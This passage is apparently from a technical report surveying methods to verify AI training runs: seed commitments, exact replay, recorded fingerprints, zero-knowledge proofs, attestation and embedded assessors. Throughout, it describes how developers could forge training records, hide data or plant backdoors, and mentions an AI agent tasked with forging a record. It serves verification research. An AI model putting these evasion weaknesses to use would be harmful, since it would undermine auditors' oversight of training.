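### Could a forgery be exact?

If the verifier accepts no error, the forger needs a replacement batch that produces exactly the same update as the original. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which presents a cryptographic scheme for proving unlearning, calls this exact forgery, as opposed to approximate forgery, where the two updates are only close. Its definition allows the two batches to differ in size.

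In the attacks that Baluta and colleagues studied, the forger chooses replacement examples from the rest of the training set. Suliman and colleagues asked whether a forger could do better by inventing new examples. They proved that in fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, two different examples with ordinary labels never have the same gradient. Exact forgery is therefore impossible in these networks if each batch contains a single example.

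With larger batches, however, there can be infinitely many ways to alter the examples without changing the average gradient. This is true if db > d₁(d + b), where d is the number of inputs per example, b is the number of examples in the batch and d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. For a batch of 32 digit images with 784 pixels each, the condition holds if the first hidden layer has at most 30 units. Suliman and colleagues constructed such a batch for a network with eight units in that layer.

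The altered images may not be valid, though. Image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the method doesn't guarantee that the new values will fit. A verifier who checks the file format would reject images with invalid values. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid batch and conjecture that none exists. Text presents a similar obstacle because tokens come from a fixed list, so a forger can't adjust one slightly.

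Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible examples would work as a forgery, counting every example whose gradient is within ε of the target's. In linear regression, the exact forgeries lie along curves, which have no volume. A forger can find them by solving equations, but someone drawing examples at random would essentially never hit one.

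For more general models, they show that the volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is again the number of inputs and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing an example hardly changes its gradient. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance shrinks this bound by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. This is consistent with the large errors Suliman and colleagues found when forgers searched at random.

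Dixit and colleagues infer that a successful forger would have to use unusual data, which a verifier could detect by testing whether the declared batches look like samples from the declared source. This seems plausible for images with odd pixel values but less convincing for web text, which is full of near-copies of the same document. Their probability results assume that the data has no such clusters. A near-copy has almost the same gradient as the original and looks natural, so a developer could use one to deny having trained on a publisher's exact file. It would be less useful for hiding training on virology, since the copy would also be about virology.

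### Deriving the seed from the data

All of these results concern how closely a forger can match a given step. Choi and colleagues instead take away the freedom that makes forging possible. Their aim is to meet the uniqueness requirement in their definition. Before training, the developer does the following:

1. It fixes the dataset and hashes every document separately.
2. It joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its own choosing and hashes the result. This final hash is the seed.
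3. It feeds the seed into public pseudorandom generators, which are programs that turn a short seed into a long random-looking output. One output sets the starting weights and another sets the order of the documents.
4. It holds back the last documents in that order for testing and trains on the rest.

In symbols, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ means joining end to end, and s_rand is the number the developer chose. That number allows the developer to run several experiments on the same data. The verifier can recompute the seed from the document hashes alone, then check that the starting weights and the order match it.

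Suppose the developer trained on a corpus that included the virology papers and now wants to declare one without them. Removing a single paper, or changing one bit of it, changes the seed. The new seed produces different starting weights, so the first checkpoint in the record is wrong. It also reorders the whole corpus, so the later checkpoints were trained on documents in the wrong order. Because every batch changes, the developer can't replace one and leave the rest alone, as Thudi and colleagues' forger can.

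The scheme also blocks data designed to push the weights in a chosen direction. To design such data, the forger has to know what the weights will be when training reaches it. Those weights depend on the starting weights and the order of the data, which both depend on the hash of the finished dataset, including the data the forger is still designing.

### What the seed depends on

Choi and colleagues treat the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are completely unpredictable. Under this assumption, a forger could find two datasets with similar orders only by trial and error, which would take far too long for a large corpus. No real hash function is a perfect random oracle, and they leave the choice of a suitable substitute to future work. They also assume that nobody can make data that pushes the weights in the same direction whatever their current values.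 No method for this was known when they wrote.

A third assumption is that a forger can't keep trying seeds until an honest run on the false dataset happens to end at the published weights. Choi and colleagues support this with a symmetry argument. Swapping units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible arrangements. Neither training nor the random choice of starting weights favours any arrangement, so a run is equally likely to end at any rearranged version of the same solution. If these versions are far apart, the chance of landing near the published one is tiny.

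The argument is informal and has exceptions, such as linear regression, where every run reaches the same solution. Choi and colleagues also describe a two-layer network trained on labels that are all zero, so every run ends with all weights at zero and rearranging them changes nothing. They don't know exactly which conditions rule out such cases. For a particular model, though, a verifier can rearrange the final weights and measure how far they move.

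Even if every assumption holds, the seed covers only the data that went into it. A developer could hash the clean corpus, follow the resulting order and insert extra batches of virology papers between the others. The seed would not change, so the verifier would have to detect the extra data by replaying segments of the training run.

The data also has to exist before training starts. If it arrives in instalments, the developer can compute a new seed for each one, provided each is too large for the developer to try different orders until it finds one it likes. Reinforcement learning doesn't qualify, because the model generates its data during training. The developer could hash each batch of the model's attempts as it appears, but by then it knows the current weights, so it could discard attempts and generate new ones until a batch moved the weights where it wanted. Choi and colleagues say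 their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, or to methods that train several models together. For a model like the largest in *K2-Horizon*, the seed could cover pretraining but not the later training of five copies on their own attempts.

### Why it matters when cooperation begins

A developer who starts cooperating after training already has the final weights and every checkpoint, and can look for the most convenient dataset that fits them. If the run used an ordinary seed, nothing connects that seed to the data. The verifier has to hold reruns to a tight tolerance, preferably on the original hardware, and hope that nobody has found a better way to forge a training history.

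A developer who commits to its dataset before training can't fit the data to the weights in this way, and committing early adds very little overhead. Choi and colleagues require the developer to hash the dataset, use the starting weights and data order that the hash determines, and keep the other random seeds so that the verifier can replay the run. These steps can't be added after training, because a different seed would have produced a different model.

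Liu and Sharma extend the commitment to cover the whole training run. The verifier knows the complete starting state. At every update, a program on the developer's machines records a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after, and links each record to the previous one. If the developer later swaps a batch, the new batch's hash won't match the recorded one. The program also replays a random sample of updates while training continues. In tests on a model with 2 billion weights, recording and replaying 1% of the updates slowed training by at most 19%.

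This approach could also be useful for reinforcement learning. It would establish which attempts went into each update, but not how the developer obtained or selected them. In the fast version, the guarantee holds only if the developer can't tamper with the recording program. That program is disguised to make it hard to alter, but it runs on hardware the developer controls.

Records that begin late still have some value. If the developer used deterministic software and kept its checkpoints, a verifier could apply Baluta and colleagues' conditions to those checkpoints years later. But the conditions apply to one training step at a time, and the largest run in *K2-Horizon* has 450,000 steps in pretraining alone.

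## Training runs recorded so that every step can be checked

A verifier who has to tolerate rounding noise may also accept small lies. A developer who plans for an audit before training starts can remove the noise, so that an honest replay produces exactly the recorded weights. The developer can also record every step, leaving no gaps between entries where unrecorded changes could occur. The available designs differ mainly in how much they slow training and whom the verifier has to trust.

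### Recording how each number was rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects that the company added data or skipped work. The client asks an auditor to repeat the whole run. If the auditor uses a different type of graphics processor, the two runs would normally end in different weights even if both were honest.

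Differences between processors' results first appear in the last digits of a number. The trainer therefore calculates with 64 bits per number and rounds the results to 32 bits after each layer of the network. This usually removes the difference, but not when a value is almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if two machines rounded to whole numbers and one got 2.4999 while the other got 2.5001, the first would round down to 2 and the second would round up to 3, turning a difference of 0.0002 into a difference of 1.

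To prevent this, the trainer logs whether it rounded up or down for each value near a halfway point, and the auditor rounds those values the same way. For all other values, the auditor ignores the trainer's choice, because copying it could cause a mismatch. For example, if the trainer got 2.9999 and rounded up to 3, an auditor who got 3.0001 and copied "up" would get 4.

Once honest runs give identical weights, the trainer and the auditor can compare hashes. Each builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of its checkpoints. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes one level down, follow the earliest branch that differs, and repeat until they reach the first checkpoint they disagree on. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 rounds. A judge without enough compute to repeat the training then has to re-run only the segment that ends at that checkpoint.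 This also protects the trainer, because the re-run will show when an auditor's accusation is false.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuned GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia card. Every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, whereas saving the weights would take 2.78 gigabytes per step. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, fewer than one in ten million of those logged, but the trainer has to log them all because it can't predict which ones will need correcting.

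The log also gives a dishonest trainer some choice over the final model. If n values fall near a halfway point, the trainer could try different roundings, up to 2ⁿ combinations, and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because all of these models are trained on the declared data. They also found that rounding differences change a model much less than shuffling its training data does. They leave to future work both a full analysis of this attack and training spread across many processors, which every large model needs. The auditor also has to repeat the entire run, and the trainer has to trust the auditor with the weights.

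### Fixing the order of every operation

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a log by making every machine do the same arithmetic in the same order. In September 2026 they released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, along with its training data, training code, checkpoints and a program for auditing any step.

Ordinary deterministic software repeats its results only on the same type of machine. Gensyn's library, RepOps, is designed to give identical results on Nvidia graphics processors, Apple chips and ordinary computer processors. It adds up every sum in a fixed order and removes other differences between chips. For example, some chips round once when calculating a × b + c and others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's graphics processors replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps does this on every chip. Each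 random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, not on which processor generates it.

The data must also be in a fixed order. The order in which a cluster processes examples normally depends on how many processors it has, so a single machine would process them in a different order. Donaghy and colleagues define one numbered sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long, which depends only on the seed and the dataset. Every step uses the next stretch of this sequence. In a cluster of R processors, processor r takes the windows whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. Each step therefore uses the same windows however many processors there are.

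An auditor with one ordinary machine can then repeat the work of all 48 processors in the original cluster, one at a time. The audit program adds up the processors' gradients in the order the cluster used, first among the eight processors in each server and then between pairs of servers, and the result matches the original bit for bit.

After every step, the cluster hashed its data, weights, gradients and optimizer state (the running averages that help determine how far each weight moves). It also saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. To check a step between two checkpoints, the auditor starts from the earlier one, replays forward and compares hashes. The training run stopped several times, and after each restart the team confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes as before.

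Records are much harder to forge under this scheme than under the earlier ones, because a replacement batch would have to produce exactly the same update as the original. A single undeclared virology paper in a batch would almost certainly change the hash for that step.

### What exact replay costs

On the full cluster, the reproducible version was 5.2 times slower than an optimized version of the same model in PyTorch, a standard software library for training. It processed about 217,000 tokens per second, compared with about 1.14 million for the PyTorch version, and used about 5% of the processors' theoretical capacity, compared with 27%.

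Those figures leave out the hashing, which took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. With hashing, the reproducible version was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the graphics processors.

Doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers had already reduced the slowdown. The reproducible version with 16-bit numbers was about 1.7 times slower than the 8-bit one. Partly because of the slowdown, OPEN-1B trained on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model, and its average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A leading developer is unlikely to accept such a slowdown on its largest runs unless a law or a treaty requires it.

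Auditing the run also takes a lot of computation. One H100 processor would need about a day to replay 100 steps and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run, assuming it matched the speed each H100 reached when the team ran the model on a single server. A laptop would take much longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many people to audit different steps so that together they cover the whole run.

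Checking every segment requires some coordination. The run has about 810 segments between checkpoints, and if 810 volunteers each picked one at random, about 37% of the segments would remain unchecked. Other people can confirm a reported failure by repeating the step that failed, but they can't confirm a reported success without redoing the whole check. Until trustworthy auditors have covered every segment, the public has results for only a sample of the run, though those results are free of rounding noise.

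RepOps is proprietary, so auditors have to check Gensyn's run with Gensyn's library. If the library did something undeclared during training, it could do the same during the audit, and the hashes would still match. An independent version of the library would help rule this out. The release also covers only pretraining, so it does not show that the method works for reinforcement learning.

### Replaying on the developer's own machines

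Liu and Sharma's recording program replays some of the updates itself, so the verifier can check the chain of records instead of repeating any training. The program signs each entry with a key it uses only once. It derives the next key with a one-way function, so someone who steals the current key can't work out the earlier ones and rewrite old entries.

Saving billions of weights at every update would be far too slow, so the program stores only a fingerprint. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q that has far fewer columns than rows, then hashes the result, θQ. The multiplication replaces each row of weights with a short list of weighted sums. A change δ to a row leaves its sums unchanged only if δQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l columns, such a change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row. For example, if the program calculates ten sums from a row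 of 1,000 weights, changing ten or fewer weights always changes at least one sum.

The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to insert an unrecorded update between them. A developer could instead cheat within an update, for example by adding undeclared virology papers to the batch. The program detects this by replaying the update on the declared batch. It selects which updates to replay by hashing a record of each one that already includes the result, so the developer can't cheat only on updates it knows won't be replayed. The developer also can't keep restarting until its cheating escapes selection, because the verifier registers each attempt and rejects abandoned runs.

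The program detects undeclared data when it replays the update that used it, because the data changed the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full.

The guarantee is much weaker if the developer directly edits the weights but not the optimizer state. If the fingerprint also stays the same, the proof relies on the replay comparing one randomly chosen weight. An edit to 1,000 of 2 billion weights would then have a one in two million chance of detection, even if the program replays that update. Liu and Sharma tried to make harmful edits of this kind to a model with 100 million weights, changing its output on chosen text while keeping the fingerprint fixed. The fingerprint check caught every attempt they report, but they have no proof that a better attack would fail.

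Liu and Sharma also tested the system by adding, removing and replacing training text. With 1% of updates replayed, it almost always detected changes involving enough text to plant a backdoor, according to earlier research on how much that takes. The memorization test from Choi and colleagues' protocol could not reliably detect added text, and a system that copies the full training state at every step was much slower. However, Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run. If the same text were packed into a handful of updates, their system would usually miss it.

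The slowdown was at most 19%, and memory use rose by at most 11%, for a model with 2 billion weights on two graphics processors. This is far less overhead than OPEN-1B's method adds, mainly because each replay happens on the machine that did the training and doesn't have to match any other hardware.

In exchange, the verifier has to trust the recording program, part of which runs in the same Python process as the developer's code. Liu and Sharma check for changes to the program's functions, but they describe the protection within Python as best-effort. They asked an AI agent running Kimi K3 to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours, but a developer with something to hide could try for much longer. They have not commissioned a full professional security audit. A zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly would remove the need to trust it, but would take far more computation.

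The record contains a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in the training data, which makes it especially useful for checking claims that particular text was excluded. The verifier can look up passages from a virology paper without seeing the rest of the corpus. The lookup finds any unchanged passage of at least L tokens, so it still works if a line break has changed, unlike a Merkle proof of absence, but it would miss a paraphrase.

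### Checking a fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning is easier to audit because it is shorter and often changes only a small part of the model. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In *OVIG*, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals of training on whatever hardware its members have. In *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), an auditor checks each step as soon as the trainer finishes it. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses the trainer's own figures to decide which steps to replay.

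| | *OVIG* | Seddik and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor replays | Random intervals of up to 2,000 steps | Each step, but only the last layers | Intervals leading to selected steps |
| What has to match | Gradients, within a measured tolerance | Last-layer weights, within a tolerance | Training state and reported figures, exactly |
| Auditor's hardware | Can differ from the trainer's | Same as the trainer's | Same as the trainer's |
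| Largest model tested | 4 billion weights, most of them frozen | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion for an audit, 14 billion for replay alone |
| Reported cost | 14.3% more computation in total | Checking a step is up to three times faster than training it | Training is 13.4% to 49.9% slower at 7 billion weights, plus the cost of replay |

Unlike OPEN-1B, *OVIG* allows for different results on different machines. Before training, gradients from honest runs on ten types of graphics processor are compared to set limits on how much they may differ. During the audit, each committee member replays an interval, then calculates the gradient at both the replayed and the recorded weights on the same batch. The interval fails if the two gradients differ by more than the limits allow.

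Gradients were a better signal than weights over long intervals. In one experiment, the attacker pushed a language model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as each check would allow. With 2,000-step intervals, every attack succeeded against a limit on the distance between weights, and none succeeded against the gradient check. Under the settings tested, the gradient check rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals. Long intervals also make the records much smaller. For a simulated run of a million steps, saving only the interval endpoints reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Srivastava and colleagues' rounding logs would need about 1,149 times as much storage as the endpoints.

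These attack results apply only to the intervals the committee opens. The 14.3% overhead is for a five-member committee that opens 5% of the intervals, so an attack confined to one interval would go unnoticed 95% of the time. The system relies on deposits to discourage such attacks and on most of the committee being honest.

Seddik and colleagues' method is faster because the auditor freezes the earlier layers and doesn't have to calculate their gradients. Over a single step, freezing them doesn't change the update to the last layers, so an honest trainer's result should match the auditor's apart from rounding. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's don't, and the check becomes less reliable. The auditor therefore needs to follow the training as it happens.

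In most of the models tested, comparing only the final layer revealed poisoning once about 10% of a batch was malicious. For one Llama model, the threshold was 50%, although comparing a few more layers made the test more sensitive. The check also detected extra training steps that the trainer had hidden. But a backdoor may need far fewer malicious examples than the check needs to detect poisoning, and because the auditor never compares the earlier layers, a trainer could edit those directly. The method is also a poor fit for LoRA, which usually leaves the final layer unchanged.

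In Xia and colleagues' method, the trainer commits to its records before the auditor chooses which steps to check. The auditor then takes about 80% of its sample from the 15% of steps with the most unusual reported losses and weight changes, and picks the rest at random. To test the method, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and one skipped update in a 100-step run of a model with 7 billion weights. The auditor selected ten steps, accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth, where the trainer had reported no change in the weights but replaying the step produced one.

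Whether targeting unusual steps saves time depends on the type of cheating. On a smaller model, it cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer had briefly quadrupled the learning rate. When the trainer had skipped updates instead, none of the altered steps looked unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random sampling. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using the locations of the altered steps, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A trainer could also report false figures to make a suspicious step look normal, and the auditor would discover this only by replaying that step.

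Their measurements suggest that making a run exactly replayable slows training much less when the auditor has the same hardware as the trainer. At 7 billion weights, deterministic software accounted for nearly all of the 13.4% to 49.9% slowdown, while hashing and recording added less than 1%. They replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. These were LoRA runs, so the slowdown could be larger for pretraining on thousands of processors. Still, much of OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown may come from letting anyone check the run on almost any machine.

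### From the record to the delivered model

Even a perfect training record is useless if the developer delivers a different model. Xia and colleagues therefore include a hash of the final weights in the record before the audit begins. Liu and Sharma have the verifier calculate the fingerprint of the delivered weights, find it in the record, and then check a full hash and a random sample of individual weights. *OVIG* also requires the record to begin with the declared starting model and checks that the weights meant to stay frozen have not changed. Neighbouring intervals share an endpoint, so the developer cannot hide extra training between them.

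A developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch depends on the starting weights. OPEN-1B's starting weights came from a public seed, so anyone can regenerate them and confirm that they contain nothing from an earlier model. Liu and Sharma make no claim about where the starting weights came from, because they want their system to work for fine-tuning too. If those weights came from an earlier model, the verifier would also need a record of that model's training.

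A developer could also hide the virology papers in the training program itself and leave them out of the recorded data. Liu and Sharma prevent this by measuring the compiled program and limiting its size.

The record also has to cover steps that don't use data, such as the checkpoint merging in *K2-Horizon*. The records described here link each set of weights to one earlier set, so they would need a new kind of entry for merges.

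Even a complete record covers only one set of weights. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on virology papers, the hash will change, and anyone who downloads the new version can see that it doesn't match the record. People who use the model through a website can't check this because they never receive the weights. Harmless changes also alter the hash. For example, developers often store weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and they would have to record that conversion too so that a verifier could repeat it.

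Replay can confirm that the declared text went into the model, but not where the text came from. Suppose the clean corpus includes biology lessons written by another model that had trained on the virology papers. Every step would replay correctly, and a search for passages from the papers might find nothing, but the new model could still learn some of the papers' content. Xia and colleagues say their audit is not meant to detect harmful data that the trainer has declared.

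OPEN-1B's 332 million documents come from four public datasets, so a verifier can at least compare them with the originals. If a developer generated training text with its own model, the record would have to include that model, the prompts and the random seeds. A verifier could then regenerate a sample of the text, just as it would replay a sample of the training, and ask for the generating model's training record. If the developer bought the text from another company's online service, the developer wouldn't have the model's weights or records, so the verifier would also need that company's cooperation.

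## Checking records that the developer will not publish

Most of the checks described so far require a verifier to read the training data and load the weights, but leading developers usually keep both secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's information could help malicious actors and that some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. In the virology example, publishing a list of the papers that the developer removed would also help anyone looking for hazardous material. The developer can still allow a check without publishing anything, either by proving facts about its records cryptographically or by letting a few trusted people read them.

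### What a zero-knowledge proof of training certifies

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof by three properties: an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Many practical systems relax the second property slightly and protect only against provers with limited computing power.

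For training, the developer publishes hashes of the starting weights w₀, the dataset D and the final weights w_T. It then proves that it has files with those hashes for which

w_T = Train(w₀, D)

where Train is the declared training program, including its settings and the order of the data. The verifier never sees the files. The proof does the same job as replaying every step, and because its arithmetic is exact, it has no tolerance for a forger to exploit.

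But the equation doesn't describe what D contains, so to support the claim about virology, the developer would also have to prove that its filter finds no virology papers in D. Balan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing pipelines could not fully verify the step that turns raw data into a training set. They also knew of no system that linked proofs for every stage, from collecting the data to answering a user.

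To build a proof, the prover rewrites the computation as equations over a finite set of numbers, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. A matrix multiplication becomes a set of sums of products. For functions that are awkward to write this way, the prover shows that each input and its output appear as a pair in a public table. The prover also commits to the intermediate values, and the verifier tests them with random questions. Many systems use a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n rounds of questions. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a prover who lies about the total will almost certainly fail one of them.

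### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes far more computation than the training step it describes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compiles the computing requirements that developers of proof systems have reported and adds its own measurements of six provers. It attributes the extra computation partly to hardware, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one LoRA fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

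The table also includes a figure for Kaizen, an earlier system for proving full training steps. The figure comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that proves something different. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What the proof certifies | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
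| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| VFT | One LoRA fine-tuning step | Size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| VeriDP | That training limited each example's influence and added the declared noise | Up to 11.2 million weights | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example |
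| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on text chosen by an auditor | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long to prove a step as to perform it. Even at 249 seconds per step, proving the 450,000 pretraining steps of the largest *K2-Horizon* model one after another would take about three and a half years, and each of those steps involved far more computation than a LoRA step. Splitting the work among many machines would finish it sooner but would not lower the total cost. VFT can combine its proofs into a single certificate for a whole run, which makes checking easier, but someone still has to prove each step.

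The existing provers also replace the floating-point numbers used in training with whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. A developer who trained with floating-point numbers, as is normal, would therefore be proving a slightly different computation from the one its processors ran.

### Proving a property of the finished model

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by leaving the training out of the proof. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and a range of acceptable values. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't tune the model to it. The developer runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights produce the reported value. The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted, and the auditor sees neither the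 weights nor the training data.

This doesn't show how the developer trained the model, although the paper describes it as a proof of training. A developer could train on the virology papers, fine-tune the model to do badly on virology questions, and then prove that it does badly on them.

The method could still help an auditor look for traces of training data. Liang and colleagues suggest asking for the loss on one particular text, since an unusually low loss can mean that the model has memorized it. An auditor could submit a virology paper and receive a trustworthy loss figure without handling the weights. A 10,000-token paper would be split into about 20 passages of 512 tokens, and proving the loss on all of them would take roughly 44 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. The complete proof would take longer, because the reported times cover only the main operations in the model.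 The proof also uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the auditor would need some assurance that the copy behaves like the original.

Similar proofs could show people who use a model through a website that an answer came from the weights the developer committed to. Until recently, producing them was too slow for ordinary use. zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes just under 15 minutes to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. But Xia and colleagues also list a newer system, Attestable, whose vendor reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100 GPU.

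### Tapping the cables between servers

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed recording the whole of a pretraining run but proving only small, randomly chosen parts of it. The protocol works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure.
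2. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the declared procedure.
3. During training, the processors hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, with each step linked to the one before.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain, and only then reveals which steps and values it wants to check.
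5. The developer reloads the weights for a chosen step and runs it again. It then gives the results to a proof program, which checks that they match the published hashes and recalculates a random sample of them.

The developer produces all of these hashes itself, so it could publish a consistent set for computations that its machines never performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the auditor install its own devices, called network taps, on the cables between servers to hash the data passing through. Servers working on the same model exchange gradients and pieces of the weights at every step. If the software is deterministic, this traffic depends only on the step's inputs, so the developer has to reproduce it exactly when the auditor challenges that step. A server that had secretly processed a virology paper would have sent different gradients.

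A cheaper version for existing clusters would use network cards with signed software to do the hashing, but the auditor would then have to trust the cards. Neither version can monitor traffic between processors inside the same server.

The proof program never repeats a whole training step, which saves a lot of work. It also reproduces the processors' floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding, so the proof covers the computation that took place. The auditor doesn't see the weights, the data or the details of the model's design.

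### How realistic is the estimate?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that recording a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

Their figure is far below an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the training compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that number for existing systems but argue that a different design can avoid most of the overhead. The two figures are not directly comparable, because existing systems prove every operation in the computation they cover, while the new design proves only a sample. Most of the new design's overhead comes from the records, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the proofs themselves to add a fraction of a percent.

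Sampling weakens the guarantee, because the auditor checks only 4,605 random entries from each set of values under challenge. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is about 63%. An undeclared document would probably alter most of the gradient, so a check on the right step should reveal it, but a small direct edit to the weights could easily go undetected. The auditor also has to choose the right step, as with ordinary replay.

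The proposal also covers claims about the content of the data. The developer can commit in advance to a limit on the share of documents that a public classifier flags, then prove the classifier's results for a random sample. This works poorly for rare documents. If 46,000 of the corpus's 100 million documents are virology papers and the auditor samples 10,000 documents, there is still a 1% chance that the sample contains no virology papers.

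The overhead estimate may be optimistic too. Most of the overhead comes from making the software deterministic, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-weight model. In the *REPLAYAUDIT* tests, it slowed fine-tuning at the same size by at least 13.4%. Large runs often split each layer between several processors, and current deterministic software cuts the speed of communication between them by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate leaves out this slowdown, which they propose to remove with new software.

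They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has done this, but VeriLoRA already proves backpropagation for a fine-tuning step on far larger models, so their claim makes sense only for the floating-point arithmetic that their design requires. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

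The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. It also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, have this structure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these three cases as extensions rather than obstacles, and argue that pretraining should come first because every later version of a model depends on it. That order is reasonable for research, but a developer could meanwhile do undeclared training in a stage that the protocol doesn't cover.

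### Trusting a chip

With hardware attestation, a security chip signs a statement about which software a machine ran, and the verifier trusts the chip instead of checking a proof. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype called AICert that uses the Trusted Platform Module, a chip found in most servers. When the machine starts, the chip records hashes of the machine's basic software, so any tampering changes the record. It then issues a certificate that ties the training code and data to the resulting weights. Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but a flaw in the chip or its software could make the certificate worthless. The prototype covered only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside party had audited it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a handful of companies control the necessary chip designs,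 which makes attestation awkward for an international agreement. They estimate that developing and installing chips designed for verification would take six to ten years.

### Letting assessors inside

Developers have recently begun giving outside assessors much more access to confidential information. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

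Anthropic went further in October 2026 and gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace and could use the same kinds of internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR may publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

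In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

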